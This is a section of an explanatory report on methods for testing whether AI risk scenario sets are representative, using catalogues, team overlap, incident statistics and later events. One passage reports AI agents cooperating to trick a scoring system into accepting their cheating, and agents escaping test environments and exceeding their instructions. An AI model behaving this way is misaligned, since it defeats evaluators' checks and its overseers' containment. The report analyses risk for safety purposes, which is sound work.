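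The form of the question can matter more than any of this. Slovic and colleagues also report a study in which four groups each answered a differently worded question about how deadly various conditions were. When converted to the same scale, the average answers for heart attacks ranged from 131 to 27,477 deaths per 100,000 cases. The true figure was 16,250. Anyone who asks experts for the yearly probability of an AI disaster could also ask how many such disasters they would expect in 1,000 years, and check whether the two answers match.

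## Tests of whether a scenario set is representative

Better questions can improve experts' probability estimates for each scenario, but they don't show whether the list leaves out most of the harm. Transport distance would measure that gap directly if anyone had the full distribution of AI losses. Without that distribution, analysts have to use indirect tests. They can compare the list with a catalogue of risks or with another team's list, check it against real events, or change it slightly and see whether their conclusions change. These tests are more useful for finding problems with a list than for confirming that it is representative.

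### Comparing the set with a catalogue

In a taxonomy audit, an analyst sorts the scenarios into the categories of a published catalogue and compares the set's share in each category with the catalogue's. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit of 1,535 scenarios that test how AI models behave when several parties have partly conflicting interests. A language model wrote the scenarios from entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. In one scenario, two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons.

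| Domain | Share of repository | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Privacy and security | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| Misinformation | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 27.0% | 26.3% |

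They summarised the comparison with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

distance = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the catalogue's share in domain i and qᵢ is the set's. The distance is 0% if the shares are identical and 100% if the set and the catalogue have no domain in common. It is about 6.4% for these scenarios, and Cobben and colleagues conclude that the set covers the taxonomy faithfully.

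But the language model judged that only 604 of the repository's 1,612 entries involved a strategic interaction, so the other 1,008 never became scenarios. The domains' shares hardly changed because the losses were spread fairly evenly across them. An audit with seven categories can't detect what is missing within each one.

Matching the catalogue's proportions is also a doubtful goal because, like the shares in a collection of emissions pathways, they reflect what authors chose to write about, not probability or loss. If one analyst picked only mild scenarios from each domain and another picked only disasters, both sets would have a distance of zero as long as they matched the catalogue's proportions. Comparing severity as well would help only if reliable severity figures existed. Cobben and colleagues had a language model score each scenario from 1 to 10, but they present the scores only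 as description because they did not validate them independently.

Short lists do badly on this test whatever their quality. Five equally weighted scenarios have a distance of at least 17.6% from the repository, even with one in each of the five largest domains. SaferAI's nine cyber models all belong under malicious actors, so their distance is 83.8%, though they were never meant to cover AI harm in general.

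The useful result for a short list is which domains it leaves empty, and whether its authors can justify leaving them out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of twelve companies monitor only two to four areas of risk, and that most give no reason for their selection. Even a list that covered every domain would leave out harms that nobody has named. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that systems optimised for anticipated risks often remain vulnerable to unanticipated ones.

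### How driving engineers measure coverage

Engineers who test self-driving cars have more exact measures. They define the conditions a car should be able to handle, such as motorways in daylight, and ask how much of that domain their scenarios cover. (In scenario discovery, "coverage" means something else, the share of simulated failures inside a box.)

One measure proposed by de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, checks every combination of a scenario category and a descriptive tag:

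coverage(n) = average of min(n, N) / n over all combinations

N is the number of scenarios with a given combination, and n is the number required. SaferAI's nine models cover five of the 20 possible pairs of attacker and target, so coverage(1) is 25%. Requiring two scenarios per pair lowers coverage to 20%, because two of the five pairs have only one scenario and each counts as half. Coverage of 100% would not be a sensible goal here, since some pairs are implausible.

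Another measure is the share of driving time that falls within at least one scenario. De Gelder and colleagues tested ten scenario categories on drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways and found that at least one category applied about 75% of the time. In the remaining quarter, there was either no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted any of the ten descriptions. They note that adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%. An AI developer could also reach 100% by adding "any other misuse" to a list, without learning what that misuse might be.

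A set with full coverage also covers only the recorded data. These recordings show cars and lorries on motorways, so a set could cover every second of them without including a pedestrian. De Gelder and colleagues leave the completeness of the data to future research. A fixed list of categories has a similar limit. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) assesses driving data against 95 types of conflict from a large American study of everyday driving. Data with examples of 76 types would cover 80% of that list, but a type missing from the list would not affect the score.

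*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a minimum set as the smallest one that meets a list of coverage requirements. One requirement is that every combination of values for a chosen number of factors must appear in at least one scenario. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 full combinations, but six well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of values. A handful can therefore find faults that two factors cause together. But any three of those factors have eight combinations, so six scenarios always miss at least two of them. The method also doesn't estimate how often each scenario occurs or how large the losses would be.

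Official standards now exist too, including ISO 34505, a 2025 standard on evaluating test scenarios (*SevDiff*, 2026). But Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed experts at nine companies in six countries and found that companies still struggle to tell whether their tests are comprehensive enough (*In the Driver's Seat*, 2026). This is even harder to judge for general-purpose AI, because nobody has defined the conditions it should handle and it has no equivalent of hours driven. The approach is more promising for a narrow use, such as a bank's AI agent with one job and a few tools.

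### Comparing lists from separate teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list of faults as a catch.

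Two teams that write AI scenarios separately could do the same. Suppose one lists 20 scenarios, the other lists 15, and six appear on both lists (invented figures). Together, they have found 29 distinct scenarios. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 15 scenarios are also 30% of the total, which must therefore be about 50:

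N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. About 21 scenarios are then on neither list. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives a total of 47:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

With so few scenarios, the estimate is rough. The usual 95% range runs from 29, the number already found, to about 67.

The formula assumes that finding a scenario on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails if the teams have read the same reports. If shared reading raises the overlap from six to 12, the two lists contain 23 distinct scenarios and the formula gives a total of 25. The teams would conclude that they had missed only two, even if the true total were still 50. Asking two language models for lists would probably cause the same problem, because different models often make the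 same mistakes.

Teams that never communicate can still underestimate the total number of scenarios, because some are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 100 scenarios. Each of two teams has a 60% chance of finding each of 20 famous ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 obscure ones. On average, each list has 16 scenarios, and the lists share 7.4, almost all of them famous. The formula gives a total of about 35, so the teams would think they had missed about ten when they had missed about 75.

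Analysts could not tell from the results that the lists were dependent. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on incomplete records of actions whose true number was known. When the records lost items independently, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When some records lost a fifth more of the items that another record couldn't show, the intervals were barely wider but contained the true number only 19% of the time. Adding a third team lets analysts model some of the dependence between lists, but they still have to make an assumption that they can't test with the lists.

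The estimate also depends on when two scenarios count as the same. One judge might treat an engineered flu and an engineered smallpox as a single scenario, while another might count them separately. In the first example, a generous judge who finds ten matches would estimate a total of 30 scenarios, and a strict one who finds four would estimate 75. Impossible scenarios can also inflate the estimate. If five of the second team's 15 scenarios could never happen and so match nothing, the estimate is 50 when it should be 33.

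Most of these problems raise the overlap, though some lower it, as when teams divide up the subject in advance. A small overlap is therefore better evidence that a list is incomplete than a large overlap is that it is complete. The formula also estimates only the number of missing scenarios. The 21 missing from the first example could all be trivial, or one could be worse than the other 49 scenarios combined.

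### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

Incident records make it possible to estimate how often something unlisted will happen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of incidents, n. If 30 of 200 incidents are the only one of their kind:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n = 30 / 200 = 15%

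To see why this works, suppose the 200 incidents are put in random order. The last one is of a new kind only if no other incident shares its kind, which is true of 30 of the 200, or 15%. The next real incident should have about the same chance of being of a new kind, so a scenario set that covers every kind seen so far will miss about 15% of future incidents.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the estimate at about 0.61/n. For 200 incidents, that means a typical error of at most about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 15% from 1%. This bound assumes that incidents are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. That assumption may fail when a new model appears or criminals copy a successful attack.

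The result also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) estimated a related measure, the share of situations for which an AI system has too few examples. They sorted motion-sensor data into 14 activities, then used tilt and intensity to divide the same data into 78 finer states, and the estimated share grew. An analyst who treats all bad advice from chatbots as one kind of incident will likewise find fewer new kinds than one who separates legal, medical and financial advice.

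AI incident databases add other problems. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some patterns are inherently hard to classify. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the same database records an event that resembles an earlier incident as a "variant" of it. Overlooking variants makes the estimate too high. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 200 incidents have 100 variants, and that ten of the 30 apparently unique incidents have at least one variant. Including the variants lowers the estimate from 15% to 20/300, or about 7%.

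Many incidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes systemic underreporting of AI harms, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias as one of the main limitations of incident data. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Journalists may report the first deepfake fraud and ignore the hundredth, which would make new kinds of harm look more common than they are, while companies may keep their strangest failures secret, which would have the opposite effect.

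A developer has more control over the data because it can run its own tests. But if it recalculates the ordinary estimate after every test and stops at the first low figure, that figure may be low by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an imaginary gambler. Before each test, the gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below, say, 10%. While the true chance is higher, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The developer can therefore check after every test and stop once the gambler has 20 times the original stake.

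A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which 538 kinds of failure had been identified. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive sessions with no new kind of failure, by the same rule that gives 3/T for unlisted events.

Even a limit of 0.1% would reveal little about the rarest, most harmful incidents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for how much harm failures cause, and that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited harm. Suppose new kinds of incident cause $1 million in damage on average, except that one in a million causes $1 trillion. That exception doubles the expected damage, but a sample of 200 incidents would almost certainly not include it.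 Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by its consequences, which works only when analysts know what the poorly covered situations are.

### Checking the set against later events

A stricter test compares a scenario set with events that happened after it was published. Before making the comparison, the analyst writes down what will count as a match. Few developers' sets are specific enough for this. Of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios.

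The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the first of two useful examples from that year. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 AI agents were working in separate test environments, and agents cooperated for days on ways to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheating.

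The second is the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance says the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the exchange's own AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). They also compromised an employee's computer, according to Betz (2026), *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*.

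The table checks both events against three documents from before July 2026. CyberCube's list is ineligible because it already includes the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

| Document | Hugging Face break-in | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's nine cyber models (2025) | No match: every scenario starts with a human attacker | Partial match: criminals target a firm with money, but AI helps the attacker and is not the victim's own tool |
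| Meta's three cyber scenarios (2025) | Partial match: an AI breaks into a company without human help, but for ransom or secrets | Weak match: the scenario is a long scam that an AI runs from start to finish |
| METR's examples of agents overreaching (June 2026) | Close match: agents escape test environments and reach devices they shouldn't | No match: the examples concern agents that knowingly exceed their instructions |

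The last row comes from METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which discusses real incidents and was not meant as a scenario set. The report shows that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable in general terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. SaferAI's set therefore missed a kind of event that other researchers were already recording.

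Most of the entries are partial matches, and another analyst could reasonably score them differently. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) call it an open question how similar two scenarios must be for a valid comparison of AI systems. They expanded six uses of AI in finance, including developer productivity, into 107 scenarios, so their set is a natural one to check against the Binance theft. The set should count as a match only if at least one scenario has an outsider taking over a company's AI tool, because a looser rule could let a set pass just for mentioning that banks use AI.

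Judges who already know what happened are tempted to score matches between scenarios and events leniently, which favors vague scenarios most. "Criminals use AI to steal money" would match hundreds of events without helping anyone prepare for them. One safeguard is to give judges a mixture of real and invented events without telling them which are which. If they find matches for the invented events as often as for the real ones, the scenarios are too vague for a match to be good evidence that the set is representative.

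Two events are also far too few to test coverage. A set that covers only half of all events has a 25% chance of matching both, and two matches out of two rule out only coverage below about 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty matches out of 20 would rule out coverage below about 86%, provided the analyst chose the events at random or took every event above a fixed size. The Hugging Face and Binance cases are famous partly because they were unusual, so they are harder to match than a typical event.

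If a set includes probabilities, later events can test those too. Suppose one set put the chance of an AI-related theft of at least $5 billion within the year at 10%, and another put it at 1%. If such a theft then happened, it would be real but limited evidence for the first set, under which it was ten times as likely. None of the three documents in the table gives such a probability.

This test is harder to apply to catastrophes because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the events that AI risk models are meant to anticipate haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Even for smaller events, reported damage can vary widely between sources. A good record on thefts and break-ins is some reason to trust the people who built a scenario set, but it is hardly any evidence about their estimate for an engineered pandemic.

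### Removing and adding scenarios

The last test requires no outside data. An analyst removes one scenario at a time, recalculates the results and sees what changes. The example below uses the invented table of eight AI event families and three invented safeguards. Screening DNA orders halves the rates of both engineered germs, better network defences halve the rates of the malware and the power grid attack, and backup providers prevent 80% of the loss from outages. All figures are in billions of dollars a year.

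| Row removed | Expected loss | Saved by DNA screening | Saved by network defences | Saved by backup providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Global pandemic | 5.3 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Regional epidemic | 8.3 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Attack on several power grids | 9.3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Long outage at a large AI provider | 9.8 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

DNA screening saves the most in every row, even the one without the pandemic. Second place is less certain, because backup providers overtake network defences when the power grid attack is left out. If the three safeguards cost the same, an official could choose DNA screening with some confidence but should examine the power grid estimate more closely before choosing a second safeguard.

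Changes that alter overall scores often leave the rankings largely intact. Cobben and colleagues kept their scenarios but changed the numerical payoffs 1,000 times, preserving the order of the outcomes. No AI model moved more than two places in the ranking, but the scores fell by eight percentage points on average. The entire drop came from one type of scenario, in which two sides each wait for the other to back down.

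Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants favoured two related checks for AI risk models. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst varies each input to see how much the result changes. The other check uses Shapley values, which measure an input's importance by averaging its effect over every possible order of adding the inputs. If the same inputs rank as most important when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least coherent, but neither check shows that it is correct.

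A set can also look stable because many of its scenarios are nearly the same. If five of its ten scenarios are versions of the same pandemic, removing one hardly changes the results, even though all five may depend on the same mistaken assumption. Removing whole groups of scenarios that share a cause is a better test. In the table above, removing both engineered germs reduces the benefit of DNA screening to zero and puts network defences first.

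The analyst can calculate how large the losses from an unlisted scenario would have to be to change the choice, even though removing listed scenarios can't reveal its effect. DNA screening leads network defences by $2.75 billion a year. If better network defences would also halve the rate of a missing disaster, that disaster's expected annual loss would have to exceed $5.5 billion to change the choice. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it would have to cost more than $5.5 trillion. The official can then ask specialists whether any cyberattack could plausibly do that much damage, which is easier to discuss than whether the list is complete.

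### Matching the tests to the jobs

None of these tests can validate an estimate of the tail, because none provides evidence about both the frequency and the size of the largest losses. They are more useful for the less demanding jobs, if the analyst chooses a test that suits each one.

| Test | What it requires | Job it can support | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy audit | A catalogue made by someone else | Illustration: checking that the examples include the main known kinds of harm | Probability, loss and harms missing from the catalogue |
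| Driving-style coverage | A defined domain of use and data from it | Stress tests of an AI system with a narrow task | Whether the data are complete |
| Overlap between teams | Lists written separately, with clear rules for matching | Illustration and stress tests: deciding whether to look for more scenarios | Scenarios that all the teams tend to miss, and the loss from each |
| Good-Turing estimate | Many incidents, sorted consistently, under stable conditions | Estimating how often ordinary incidents will fall outside the set | The cost of new kinds of incident and the effect of new AI models |
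| Later events | A set and matching rules fixed in advance | Stress tests and estimates of familiar harms: finding scenarios to add or rates to correct | Catastrophes that have not happened |
| Removing and adding scenarios | Rates, losses and a choice between specific options | Choosing between safeguards | Whether an unlisted harm is large enough to reverse the choice |
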